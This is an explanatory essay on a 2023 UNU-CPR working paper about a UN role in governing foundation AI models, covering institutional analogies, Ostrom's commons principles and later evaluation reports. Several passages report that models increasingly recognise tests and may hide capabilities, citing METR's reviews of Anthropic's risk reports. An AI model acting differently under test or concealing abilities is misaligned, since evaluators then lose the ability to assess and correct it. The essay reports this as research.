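# The UNU-CPR working paper of 2023 on a UN role in governing foundation AI models

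## Summer 2023: the UN takes up AI, and a paper is written for its planned advisory body

*Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* is a working paper by Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis, published by the United Nations University Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR) in September 2023. UN Secretary-General António Guterres was then choosing experts for a new body that would advise on how the world should govern artificial intelligence, and Hausenloy and Dennis wrote to influence its agenda before it met. They mainly advised the UN to get states and companies to agree on how they should behave, and to leave technical regulation to others for now.

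### Foundation models, generative AI and frontier AI

In 2023 people often used these three terms interchangeably for the systems behind products like ChatGPT, although they mean different things.

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data at scale that people can adapt to many tasks. The usual example is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained to predict the next word in a sentence. It can write computer code, run a chatbot or, with some extra software, make a plan and carry it out. Generative AI is any AI that produces new content, such as text, images, audio or code. Frontier AI means the most capable systems of a given time, so the category changes as stronger models appear. There is no agreed test for what counts as frontier. The computing power used in training ("compute") serves as a rough stand-in because it is measurable and larger systems are generally more powerful, but Hausenloy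 and Dennis point out that compute may become a weaker guide to capability as algorithms become more efficient.

Hausenloy and Dennis settled on "foundation model" as the most concrete of the available terms. That seems reasonable for a policy paper, because the term describes how a model came about and what people can do with it, and neither changes when a competitor releases something better. But the term also covers many small or old models, while the dangers that worry them most come from the newest and strongest ones, so their recommendations mostly refer to frontier AI. They are not quite consistent about how the two terms relate. In one place they write that today's frontier systems are foundation models, and in another that frontier AI "currently includes foundation models", which is a much broader claim. The paper is probably best read as being about frontier AI, which in 2023 happened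 to consist of foundation models.

Hausenloy and Dennis use a definition of catastrophic risk from UN disaster-risk publications: the probability of events that kill more than 10 million people or cause more than $10 trillion in damage. Existential risk is the probability of human extinction or of an irreversible end to human development.

### What the parts of the UN can do

The UN has very little power beyond what its 193 member states delegate to it. The Secretary-General runs its staff, the Secretariat. He can make speeches, convene meetings, commission reports and appoint advisers, but he cannot make law or create an agency with authority over governments.

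Every member has one vote in the General Assembly, whose resolutions are mostly recommendations to states. But the Assembly controls the UN's budget and can create new bodies within the organisation. In 2025, for example, it established a 40-member scientific panel on AI under resolution 79/325, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*.

The Security Council has fifteen members, five of which have a veto. It can make decisions that all member states must obey, but its mandate is international peace and security, which covers AI only partly. An agency with its own inspectors needs a founding treaty that governments negotiate and ratify. One such agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful to military use.

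The Secretary-General picks the experts on a UN advisory body. They serve in a personal capacity and write recommendations that no government has to follow. He can set up such a body on his own authority, and Guterres did so more than once that summer. On 3 August 2023 he announced a board to advise UN leaders on science and technology in general, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General Creates Scientific Advisory Board for Independent Advice* (2023). That board is separate from the AI advisory body.

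### June to August 2023

On 12 June 2023 Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, said the alarm bells over generative AI were "deafening", and loudest from the developers who had designed it. He wanted the world to take seriously the scientists and experts who had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war. Hausenloy and Dennis placed these lines at the head of their paper. The briefing was about lies and hatred on social media, and shortly afterwards Guterres warned that generative AI must not distract from the damage digital technology was already doing, but they did not quote this warning.

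He also spoke that day about a possible new agency, an idea that Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023) traced to AI executives. OpenAI thought that a body like the IAEA could restrict the deployment of AI systems, vet compliance with safety standards and track the use of computing power. Guterres said he would favour such an agency. According to Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023), he also said he intended to create a high-level advisory body to prepare the initiatives the UN might take. He could create the advisory body himself, but SBS, the Australian broadcaster, quoted him as saying that "only member states can create" the agency.

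The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July, chaired by the United Kingdom. The UN's summary of the debate, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, lists two outside briefers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the Council that governments could not leave AI development solely to private firms and that there were still no standards for testing AI systems for misuse or safety. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wanted the UN to play a central role in governing AI and suggested a Council working group on AI, peace and security.

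In his own speech, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) gave three reasons why AI would be hard to govern. Powerful models were already widely available, people could move AI tools around the world with very little trace, and private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. All three points recur in the working paper. He then welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and named three existing bodies as models for it: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science. The entity he described would "establish and administer" agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance, a much larger role than giving advice. As a first step, he was convening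 the advisory body, which would report on the options by the end of the year, and he left the decision to the member states.

Their representatives disagreed about how much international oversight they wanted. The United Arab Emirates called for common rules "before it is too late", though not rigid ones. China stressed ethics, safety and equal access for developing countries, and Hausenloy and Dennis quote its ambassador as also wanting mankind to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The United States spoke of working with companies and asked other states to endorse its declaration on responsible military use of AI. According to the UN's summary, Mozambique's deputy foreign minister favoured outright an intergovernmental agreement to govern and monitor AI, but Hausenloy and Dennis quote him as wanting a treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged. Russia's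 representative doubted that the subject belonged in the Council and, according to Digital Watch's *Insights from UN Security Council's AI meeting, key takeaways*, preferred that experts discuss it over several years. There was real demand for some kind of international oversight, but it fell some way short of a demand for an agency.

On 9 August the office of Guterres's technology envoy opened a public call for members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body). Anyone could nominate an expert, or themselves, until 31 August. Moreira (2023), in *UN Public Call now open for Nominations to Global Advisory Body*, forwarded the announcement to a civil-society mailing list. The idea for the body predated ChatGPT. The United Nations' *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* traces it to Guterres's 2020 plan for digital cooperation. The same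 page also called for papers of about 2,000 words on the key issues, current efforts and possible models of global AI governance, for the new members to use as background.

The call for members drew more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries, according to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity*. The body was then planned to have up to 32 experts, according to the United Nations' *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. In its September *Letter re High Level Advisory Board on AI* (2023), Global Partners Digital asked the envoy's office to publish its criteria for judging candidates. It also objected that the public call said only that civil society groups "may" be included, although the 2020 plan had listed them among the body's participants.

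### The paper and its three claims

Hausenloy and Dennis wrote for the planned advisory body, though they said their recommendations could apply across the UN system. The title page lists Hausenloy at the United Nations University and Dennis at Princeton University. Their paper is about forty pages long, far too long for the UN's call for papers, but it covers mostly the same topics as the call.

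UNU-CPR warns on the cover that its working papers have not been peer reviewed or thoroughly edited. This paper gives the Mozambican minister two different first names, and the page numbers in its tables of contents do not match the pages. These errors do not affect the argument, but they are a reason to check the paper's figures before repeating them.

The date is also slightly uncertain. The cover is dated September 2023, but *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), the two authors' next paper, cites it as a July publication. They quote testimony given to the US Senate on 26 July, so they cannot have finished it before then, and they describe the General Assembly's September session as still to come. They most likely wrote it in late July and August, in the weeks after the Security Council meeting.

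In their acknowledgements, Hausenloy and Dennis thank nine people for discussion and input, including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the most prominent scientists to warn about AI risk; Lennart Heim, who studies how governments could use control over computing power to govern AI; and Robert Trager, a scholar of international AI governance. Bengio and Trager also co-wrote a July 2023 paper, led by Lewis Ho of DeepMind, that proposed new international institutions for advanced AI. Hausenloy and Dennis assess those proposals in their own paper. Being thanked doesn't mean that these people endorsed the paper, but Hausenloy and Dennis were evidently in touch with people whose ideas they were criticising.

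The paper has three parts, each with one main claim:

1. Foundation models and the particular problems they pose should be the central focus of the UN's work on AI.
2. No existing international institution offers a model that the UN could simply copy to deal with the risks from frontier AI.
3. Any UN body for AI should concentrate on building norms and consensus rather than on technical regulation.

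Norm-building here means getting states and companies to agree on expected conduct, without any power to inspect or punish. Hausenloy and Dennis support the second and third claims by reviewing four institutions and the UN's own strengths and limits. They then set out eight functions for the UN, one for each step of a framework from the Nobel laureate Elinor Ostrom on how people who share a resource can avoid ruining it.

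To support its first claim, the paper lists ten features that make foundation models hard to govern. Some concern development. Researchers do not understand how these models work internally, and the models turn out to have abilities that nobody planned. Months after the release of Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model, outsiders showed that they could adapt it to produce music by converting sounds into pictures. Tests can reveal what a model can do, but they cannot prove that it is safe. Other features concern what happens after release, when anyone with a copy can pass it across borders and remove its safeguards. The rest concern pace and resources, including how few people work on safety and how far a handful of American companies dominate the field.

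This list is persuasive about why foundation models are difficult to govern, but it is less clear why the UN should put them first. If the technology moves faster than diplomats can, and the expertise sits in a few private firms in one country, the UN might do more good elsewhere, for instance on how governments and police forces use AI. Hausenloy and Dennis acknowledge that the concentration of expertise constrains the UN. In their third claim, they in effect reply that the UN should take up the hardest part of the subject, but in a role that needs less technical skill.

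They were cautious about the UN, but not about AI policy in general. In the MAGIC paper of October 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a single international laboratory with a monopoly on developing the most advanced AI, and a ban everywhere else on training runs above a set amount of computing power. The working paper had already described nearly the same laboratory and concluded that it would probably fall short for practical and political reasons. The two positions are just about compatible, because the MAGIC paper explicitly sets political feasibility aside. The later proposal suggests that the authors saw norm-building as what the UN could manage soon, not as enough to make AI safe.

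### UNU-CPR's other paper of that autumn

UNU-CPR published a second text for the Advisory Body at almost the same time. *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence* (Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2023) is also dated September, although UNU's web page for it gives 17 October. This technical note had closer ties to the UN's own institutions. It grew out of a July 2023 workshop with more than 30 academics and UN officials, who also reviewed it. They included Amandeep Gill, the technology envoy whose office was recruiting the Advisory Body. Hausenloy and Dennis thank Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who worked at UNU-CPR, so the two texts came from colleagues with different emphases.

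The note is about AI in general. Fournier-Tombs and colleagues start from the UN's existing work on development, human rights and peace, and from harms such as biased algorithms, surveillance, disinformation that endangers peacekeepers, and low pay for data workers in poorer countries. Hausenloy and Dennis start instead from loss of control over the most powerful systems. Each paper addresses half of what Guterres said on 12 June.

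They also differ on law. Fournier-Tombs and colleagues break the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC down into parts that governments could recombine, such as a secretariat, regular scientific assessments and a governing council. One part is a convention, a binding treaty that would set out principles and leave the details to later protocols or national law. They do not insist on a new body, and their note ends with four decisions for policymakers rather than a recommended design: how to keep rules up to date, how to involve companies and civil society, how to fit global rules to regional ones, and which kinds of AI to cover, including whether to cover military uses.

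The sharpest disagreement is over speed. Hausenloy and Dennis treat the pace of AI as a reason to hold off from binding international rules. Fournier-Tombs and colleagues reject the common belief that only loose, non-binding rules can keep up, and propose a stable convention with working groups that would meet regularly to revise the detailed standards. This is a decent answer to the worry that rules will go out of date, but it does not address the years that governments might need to agree on the convention, a delay that Hausenloy and Dennis had more reason to fear.

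## September 2023: why the paper advised against copying an existing agency

In the summer of 2023, most people who wanted global oversight of AI proposed copying an existing institution. Many favoured the IAEA, while others suggested CERN (the European particle physics laboratory), ICAO or the IPCC. Hausenloy and Dennis compared each of the four with the problems foundation models pose and concluded that none was a suitable model. They also thought the proposals neglected what needed to happen by 2024, how poorer countries would benefit, and whether the UN could run such a body.

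### The ten challenges

Three of the paper's ten challenges arise while companies develop a model: its opacity, its unplanned abilities and the limits of evaluation. Experts evaluate a model mostly by prompting it and watching what it does, so they can miss whatever they did not think to ask for. Companies also did many of these evaluations on their own models.

Another three concern deployment. Models are easy to copy, people can misuse them, for example to design pathogens or spread disinformation, and the economic and military rewards are large enough to tempt developers to skimp on safety.

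The last four concern governance and resources: the speed of progress, companies' ambition to build autonomous agents, a shortage of safety researchers (100 to 500 worldwide, by the estimates the paper cites) and the dominance of a few private American firms. The paper puts the increase in model capabilities at 6- to 20-fold a year. It derives this from Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about three trends that multiply together. The number of chips used in training was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. The low end is 2 × 1.4 × 2, or nearly 6, and the high end is 5 × 2 × 2, or 20. But this measures what goes into training, and a model with ten times the input isn't necessarily ten times as capable in any sense a regulator could use.

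Three of the challenges matter most for choosing an institution. The limits of evaluation affect what an inspector could check, the ease of copying affects whether anyone could contain a dangerous model, and the dominance of American firms affects whose cooperation a regulator would need.

### How three of the challenges have held up

The claim that evaluations cannot prove a model safe has held up well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, found that computer scientists still cannot give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. It describes a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored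 about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Testing has also become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

Outside evaluators have partly addressed the complaint that companies assess themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the report in two stages. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication.

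METR had much more access for its next review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and much of it had several plausible interpretations anyway. An international inspector with full access would probably also find such evidence hard to interpret.

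Models also still spread easily, at least when developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall such a model once it is released, and that people can run it without being monitored. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that open-weight models lag the state of the art by about three months on average. If so, rules that covered only closed models would delay wide access to a given capability by only a few months.

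But Hausenloy and Dennis tend not to distinguish copying a model from training a new one. They expected that a much wider range of groups would soon be able to build foundation models. This was reasonable for a fixed level of performance: Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite estimates that the computing cost falls about tenfold every two years. But Bengio and colleagues report that the cost of training leading models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027 if this continues.

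That expense helps to explain why a few firms still dominate, though they are no longer all American. Bengio and colleagues report that 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. These are counts of models, so they don't show who has the best one. In 2023, Hausenloy and Dennis named only American firms in their list of challenges, but their recommendations treated frontier development as concentrated in the United States and China. The second description is more accurate now, and the split between two countries makes regulation harder because two rival governments would have to cooperate.

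### The IAEA: inspectors without a standard

Hausenloy and Dennis credit the IAEA with helping to prevent nuclear conflict for over 50 years and to limit nuclear weapons to nine countries, while 33 countries developed civilian nuclear power. They also think governments might track AI chips much as they track uranium, because large AI models need specialised chips from a supply chain concentrated in a few countries.

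The paper's main objection to copying an existing agency was that an AI inspector would have no agreed standards to inspect against. Governments might refuse to let inspectors into data centres, and evaluating finished models comes late in the process. Only a few dozen leading experts were conducting such evaluations at the time. The METR reviews suggest that this objection still applies.

The paper is less convincing about speed. Its evidence is that the IAEA's coordinated research projects take one to two years at best to produce results. But these are research collaborations, and an inspectorate could visit a data centre without waiting for one.

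The other objection, that the IAEA deals with states while companies build AI, also needs qualifying, because governments often agree on rules that private firms must then follow. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024) gives the example of aviation, where companies can comment on ICAO's standards but have no vote and must comply. Hausenloy and Dennis partly concede this in a footnote about climate change, where private companies are also the main emitters. The United States would still have to agree, and Hausenloy and Dennis expected it to prefer its own regulators at first.

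Nabil makes a different case against the nuclear analogy in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, an essay based on a letter to the UN's technology envoy. China, Russia and the United States broadly agree that nuclear proliferation is harmful, but experts still dispute what the long-term risks of AI are. Nabil would prefer existing UN bodies to handle AI in their own fields, such as arms control, human rights and development. This also challenges Hausenloy and Dennis, who wanted the UN to start with the extreme risks, where agreement was weakest. But Nabil describes AI's inputs as mostly digital and fairly easy to obtain, which is a poor description of frontier models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

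### CERN: two different laboratories

CERN lets countries share the cost of particle accelerators that few could afford alone. People who called for a "CERN for AI" meant two quite different things.

In the modest version, governments would pool money and computing power for research on making other people's frontier models safer, for example by predicting their abilities or detecting deception. Hausenloy and Dennis thought this could expand safety research, and noted that leading companies had already agreed to give the British government access to their models. In the ambitious version, the laboratory would be the only place in the world allowed to do frontier research, and member states would share the benefits. Hausenloy and Dennis thought this would reduce risk further, because every advanced system would be a joint project in one secure facility.

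The working paper advised against using CERN as a model. It argued that CERN is not a governance structure and never stopped anyone else from building an accelerator. CERN's founders came together because none of them could do the research alone, whereas AI companies could do theirs alone and had commercial reasons not to share it. A single centre might also narrow the range of research, so the paper suggested a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories instead.

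Most of these objections apply only to the ambitious version, because a safety research institute does not need to govern anyone. But an institute might still draw scarce researchers away from other work, and it might fail to get access to companies' models. Ho and colleagues raised both concerns about their own proposal for an AI Safety Project, but they treated them as open questions rather than as reasons to drop the idea.

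### ICAO: standards that national authorities enforce

ICAO's standards rest on a treaty, the Chicago Convention, and national authorities enforce them. Hausenloy and Dennis liked this respect for sovereignty, which might appeal to powerful states that resist global oversight. Smaller countries would also not have to devise their own safety rules. States can penalize countries that do not meet the standards by closing their airspace to flights from them, and governments could restrict AI from uncertified countries in a similar way.

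They doubted that states would agree on a founding treaty for AI, because recent negotiations on migration and the oceans had taken so long. Even an agency with a treaty can be slow, they wrote, since ICAO takes two years on average to adopt a new standard. Its standards also deal mostly with certifying and operating aircraft whose engineering is well understood, while much of the danger from frontier AI arises earlier, during research and development.

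Hausenloy and Dennis describe ICAO's process as consensus-based, but the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination describes a more flexible formal rule. The ICAO Council can adopt a standard by a two-thirds majority, and a state that objects can register its disapproval or report how its own practice differs. A similar rule for AI would keep one reluctant government from blocking everyone else, though it might also let the most important governments opt out. The Board's paper still supports the worry about delay, since some standards can take several years to introduce, test and adopt. It also points out that aviation safety rests on decades of international agreement, while countries still disagree about what counts as a safe AI system. Even so, the Board saw a case for globally coordinated minimum standards and certification, especially for high-risk AI, which is more than Hausenloy and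 Dennis wanted the UN to attempt at first.

### The IPCC: the favourite that never got a design

Hausenloy and Dennis thought the IPCC was the most promising model for a first step. It has no power over governments, but its assessments carry weight because scientists review the evidence at length and governments take part. An AI version could keep a register of AI models, forecast trends and explain the technology to officials. It might also have more credibility in China and developing countries than a Western initiative would. They also thought it would be cheap, since it could run on a sum similar to the IPCC's proposed budget for 2022, which they put at about $6 million.

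The low budget is a little misleading, because the IPCC can draw on a large body of research. According to Ho and colleagues, 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote a recent IPCC assessment using 14,000 scientific papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce. Hausenloy and Dennis recognised that researchers disagreed about how serious the risks were, companies disclosed little, and the few available experts were already busy advising national governments. Governments might also water down or ignore the findings, since the panel could not enforce anything.

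The paper promises to propose "a similar, scaled-down version" in its recommendations, but never does. It does not say who would appoint the panel's scientists, how often the panel would report or whether governments would have to approve the text. This is the biggest gap in the paper, because those choices would determine whether the panel avoided the delay and political interference that the paper criticises.

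Ho and colleagues suggested that less formal scientific panels, with less political authority, might respond faster. The *International AI Safety Report* is one example. Governments commissioned it at a British summit in November 2023, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers, but an independent team has the final say over the text.

### What the UN could offer

Hausenloy and Dennis saw the UN's membership and moral standing as its main strengths. Every country has a voice there, including those that might suffer from frontier AI without owning any of the companies that profit from it. The UN can also advise governments that lack their own experts. They cited the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which states have largely upheld through diplomatic pressure, as evidence that the UN can establish lasting norms. The example is slightly awkward for them because that treaty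 is binding, and they doubted that a binding treaty was achievable for AI.

The limits the paper lists are mostly its reasons for rejecting the IAEA and ICAO models. The UN had little technical expertise, and in research the paper cites, science and technology made up only 2% of the UN's agendas between 1980 and 2015. It had no direct authority over companies, nobody was tracking AI chips worldwide, and its members were increasingly divided. The UN was also slow. Even the Montreal Protocol, the successful agreement to protect the ozone layer, took more than a decade to phase out the harmful chemicals completely.

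The UN lacked the expertise, speed and power over companies that technical regulation needs, but it had the broad participation and moral authority that norm-building mainly needs. Hausenloy and Dennis feared that if the UN tried to regulate too early, important governments and companies would dismiss it and the attempt would distract from national regulation. Agreeing on norms would give regulators time to develop technical skills, and binding rules could come later.

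This is a sensible division of labour, but governments that cannot quickly agree on a treaty may not agree on norms of conduct either. Nabil gives the example of the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in October 2023. It passed, but even though it was not binding, it lacked the support of several states whose military conduct matters most. India and Russia were among the five countries that voted against it, and China and Israel were among the eight that abstained.

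### A few states, or one laboratory

Hausenloy and Dennis also raise a more basic objection to their own proposal, which is that a small group of countries could regulate most frontier AI without the UN. They reply that most UN members have no stake in the success of the leading companies and are therefore well placed to pressure them. But a country without a stake may also have little leverage. The United States and China together produced nearly nine in ten notable models in 2024, which supports the objection. Ho and colleagues likewise thought that smaller groups of frontier states might have to deal with urgent risks first, although this could make it harder to include other countries later. The objection is strong against a global regulator but weaker against norm-building, because people everywhere can use a model once its developer has released it.

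A month later, the two authors themselves proposed starting with a small group of states. Under their MAGIC proposal with Andrea Miotti, the United States and a few other countries would ban large training runs at home, then turn these bans into a treaty and found the exclusive laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations) per training run, which would fall as algorithms became more efficient. Governments would order cloud-computing providers to block anything larger. Later, members would monitor AI chips and restrict exports to countries that stayed out. The three authors wanted to intervene before training because a system might become dangerous before there was a finished model to evaluate.

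The two papers mostly answer different questions, since the MAGIC paper leaves political feasibility aside. It also says that other models, including a scientific observatory, could exist alongside the laboratory.

The papers disagree about whether a ban would be technically enforceable. The working paper says that the UN lacked "concrete levers" for enforcement, and that frontier AI might run on consumer hardware by the time an exclusive laboratory was ready. According to the MAGIC paper, cloud providers already tracked the size of training runs and could enforce a limit, at least in the short term. The rising cost of frontier training has since favoured the MAGIC view, because few organisations can afford the largest runs. But Bengio and colleagues warn that developers can now make a model more capable by giving it more computing power when it answers a question, which a limit on training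 would not cover.

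## September 2023: the eight functions proposed for the UN

None of the four institutions was a suitable model, so Hausenloy and Dennis turned to research on shared resources to work out what the UN should do. They began by asking why the leaders of most major AI laboratories kept building AI despite saying publicly that they worried about the harm it could do. They doubted that the leaders were advertising their products' power or distracting regulators from more immediate harms, as some observers suspected, partly because several founders had voiced the same fears before they had a company to promote. They thought the companies were caught in a tragedy of the commons, in which each party gains by overusing a shared resource and all lose when everyone does.

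### The commons at stake

Hausenloy and Dennis treat "society's capacity to benefit from AI without tipping into disaster" as a commons, like a pasture or a fishery. Institutions can adapt to new technology only at a limited speed, and developers who push ahead too fast use up that capacity. They compare it to the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases.

In an invented example, ten developers each decide whether to speed up. A developer that speeds up gains 5 points, but all ten developers, including that one, lose 1 point each. Speeding up therefore leaves a developer 4 points better off, whatever the others do. But if all ten speed up, each gains 5 and loses 10, ending at minus 5, whereas they would have stayed at zero if they had all held back. A developer that held back alone would end at minus 9, which is why Hausenloy and Dennis call unilateral restraint futile.

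A penalty of more than 4 would make restraint the better choice for every developer. Not all ten would have to take part. If six held back and four sped up, the six would end at minus 4, which is still better than minus 5. But each of the six could gain 4 by speeding up too, so something would have to hold them to the agreement.

In this example the developers bear all the losses, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that each acceleration causes a loss of only 0.4 to each of the ten developers, or 4 in total, and a loss of 6 to the rest of the world. If all ten speed up, each developer ends up 1 ahead, although the world as a whole loses as much as before. The developers would have no reason to restrain one another, so the pressure to slow down would have to come from outside. AI is probably closer to this second version, which is a good argument for involving countries that do not build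 frontier systems.

It is less clear that anyone could manage this "capacity" as a resource. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) defines a common-pool resource as one that is difficult to exclude people from and that leaves less for others when someone uses it. Society's capacity to adapt arguably fits, since regulators who are busy with one new model have less time for the next. But nobody can measure how much of it is left, and Ostrom and her colleagues warn that hard-to-measure resources are difficult to manage at any scale.

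### Where the eight principles come from

The phrase "tragedy of the commons" comes from a 1968 article by Garrett Hardin, who thought that only state control or private ownership could prevent the tragedy. Ostrom found many communities that had managed without either. Ostrom and colleagues cite a comparison of grassland in northern Asia. About three-quarters of the pasture was degraded in the Russian part, where the state had imposed collective farms, and more than a third in the Chinese part, which had tried collectives and then private plots. In the Mongolian part, where herders had kept their traditional shared system, about a tenth was degraded.

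Ostrom first looked for specific rules that successful communities had in common, but there were too many. Her team counted 27 kinds of rule just for deciding who could use a resource. She then looked for more general features that lasting systems shared and failed ones lacked, and arrived at eight "design principles". In her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* (2010), Ostrom reports a review of over 100 studies, two-thirds of which supported the principles. She also says the term "design principles" had confused many readers and that "best practices" might have been better.

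Ostrom's principles describe institutions that lasted. Hausenloy and Dennis treat them as an "eight-step framework" for avoiding the tragedy of the commons. This is a convenient way to organise recommendations, but Ostrom's evidence does not show that a new institution would succeed by following the list. Their wording is also often closer to a popular summary, Earthbound Report's *Elinor Ostrom's 8 rules for managing the commons* (2018), than to Ostrom's own. Both texts, for example, say that people are more likely to follow rules if they "had a hand in writing them". Some of the principles differ considerably from Ostrom's originals.

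### Steps one to three: priorities and participants

Ostrom's first principle is to set clear boundaries around the resource and the people entitled to use it. Hausenloy and Dennis define the resource, but their "community of benefit" is all current and future generations, which excludes nobody. In *Design principles for global commons*, Stern (2011) assessed how well each principle would work for global resources and the risks of new technologies, and the boundaries principle was the only one he rejected outright.

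The working paper's first proposed function for the UN is to focus attention on extreme risks and on keeping humans in control of advanced AI, starting while companies are still developing it. The UN would use its moral authority to remind states and companies of their responsibilities. This priority doesn't really follow from the commons argument, since someone who defined the commons the same way could just as well have started with unemployment or disinformation.

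The second principle is that rules should suit local conditions and that people's share of the costs should match their share of the benefits. Hausenloy and Dennis use only the first part. Countries would regulate in their own ways while the UN spread good practice in risk assessment, model evaluation and control of computing hardware. Practices that worked in several places could later go into international agreements. The second part would also have suited their argument, because they feared that a few companies would take the gains from AI while societies bore the losses.

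Under Ostrom's third principle, most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. Hausenloy and Dennis start with the United States and China, which create most of the risk and have the most power to reduce it. The Advisory Body would press the two countries' leading developers to work on safety and slow down, and help their governments build joint arrangements. It would also hold consultations around the world on what risks and what pace of development people would accept. Stern rewrote this principle for global problems as meaningful participation by the range of "interested and affected parties", whom the working paper also includes.

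This step also includes one of the paper's most contentious proposals, that the Advisory Body call for a halt to the open release of frontier models until the world has an acceptable system for taking measured risks. Hausenloy and Dennis also advised against widening access to frontier development, because this would amplify the risks. Poorer countries would get a say in the rules but might lose their cheapest route to the technology, and the paper does not discuss whether they would accept that.

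The consultations are the only function with a timetable, which Hausenloy and Dennis describe as the most ambitious possible. Member states would endorse the process at the General Assembly session opening in September 2023. Over the following months, the Advisory Body would travel to regional consultations in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, and combine the findings in a final report. The process could end with a draft Universal Declaration on AI at the Summit of the Future, a UN meeting planned for 2024. The first date was hardly realistic, since the paper came out that same month and the body meant to run the consultations had no members yet.

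### Steps four and five: monitoring and sanctions

In the communities Ostrom studied, the monitors were the users themselves or people accountable to them. This seems to matter a great deal, since more monitoring was associated with denser forest in a study of 178 groups of forest users that Ostrom cites. Hausenloy and Dennis suggest that monitoring of AI could start with the hardware used to train frontier models. Anyone using a large amount of this hardware would have to prove that their models met the highest safety and security standards, and developers would test the models for dangerous traits.

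The UN's fourth function would be to support a coherent international approach, not to do this checking itself. The approach would start with the leading American and Chinese laboratories and aim for standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which is not part of the UN. Hausenloy and Dennis add that companies should not develop frontier AI without restriction until governments can carry out credible evaluations. Taken literally, this calls for a conditional pause, though they do not say who would impose it. Stern's version of the principle puts more weight on independence, because the heaviest users of a resource are usually best placed to monitor it but also have reason to under-report. The same applies to AI companies that test their own models.

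Ostrom's fifth principle is graduated sanctions, which start very low and grow if someone keeps breaking the rules. Hausenloy and Dennis list fines that rise until a company complies, blocked services, cancelled government contracts, UN warnings, legal liability, and export controls on computing hardware for repeat offenders. National authorities would impose the penalties, while the UN would write guidelines and model laws, encourage countries to adopt them, and help coordinate the results.

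Suppose, as another invented example, that the UN publishes a model law requiring an independent safety test before anyone releases a frontier model. Country A adopts it. A company based in country B then offers an untested model to customers in A. A's regulator warns the company, fines it a share of its revenue in A, and keeps raising the fine. If the company still refuses the test, A blocks the service and cancels its government contracts. A can do all this under its own law, and these measures may well work if A is a large market.

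But if B has not adopted the law, the company can keep training models and selling them at home. It can also leave A's market, and the model could still harm people in A, for instance if criminals elsewhere used it for cyberattacks. In the earlier example, a developer gained a net 4 by speeding up. If exclusion from each country reduced that gain by 1, exclusion from four would make the developer indifferent, and exclusion from a fifth would make it decide not to speed up. But blocking a popular service also hurts a country's own users, so each government would prefer that others do it, which creates another commons problem, this time among governments.

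Penalties that depend on damage are also poorly suited to the extreme risks the paper focuses on. Fines and liability may deter a company from causing ordinary harm, but no company could pay for a disaster that met the paper's $10 trillion threshold. A government would need to act before a model's release to prevent such a disaster, and the developer's own government is best placed to do that.

### Steps six to eight: disputes, legitimacy and poorer countries

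The sixth principle is access to quick, cheap and local ways of settling disputes. Hausenloy and Dennis thought the UN could mediate over whether a system counts as frontier AI, whether a country has broken an agreement, or whether a company is neglecting its safety duties. They pointed to the arbitration rules of the UN Commission on International Trade Law, which businesses widely use in international commercial disputes. In the long run they wanted an arbitration body with real authority, but they thought AI was moving so fast that something less formal had to come first. The analogy with commerce is limited because companies in arbitration usually have a contract to argue about, whereas there were few agreed obligations on frontier AI in 2023, and the people most at risk might not be a party to the dispute.

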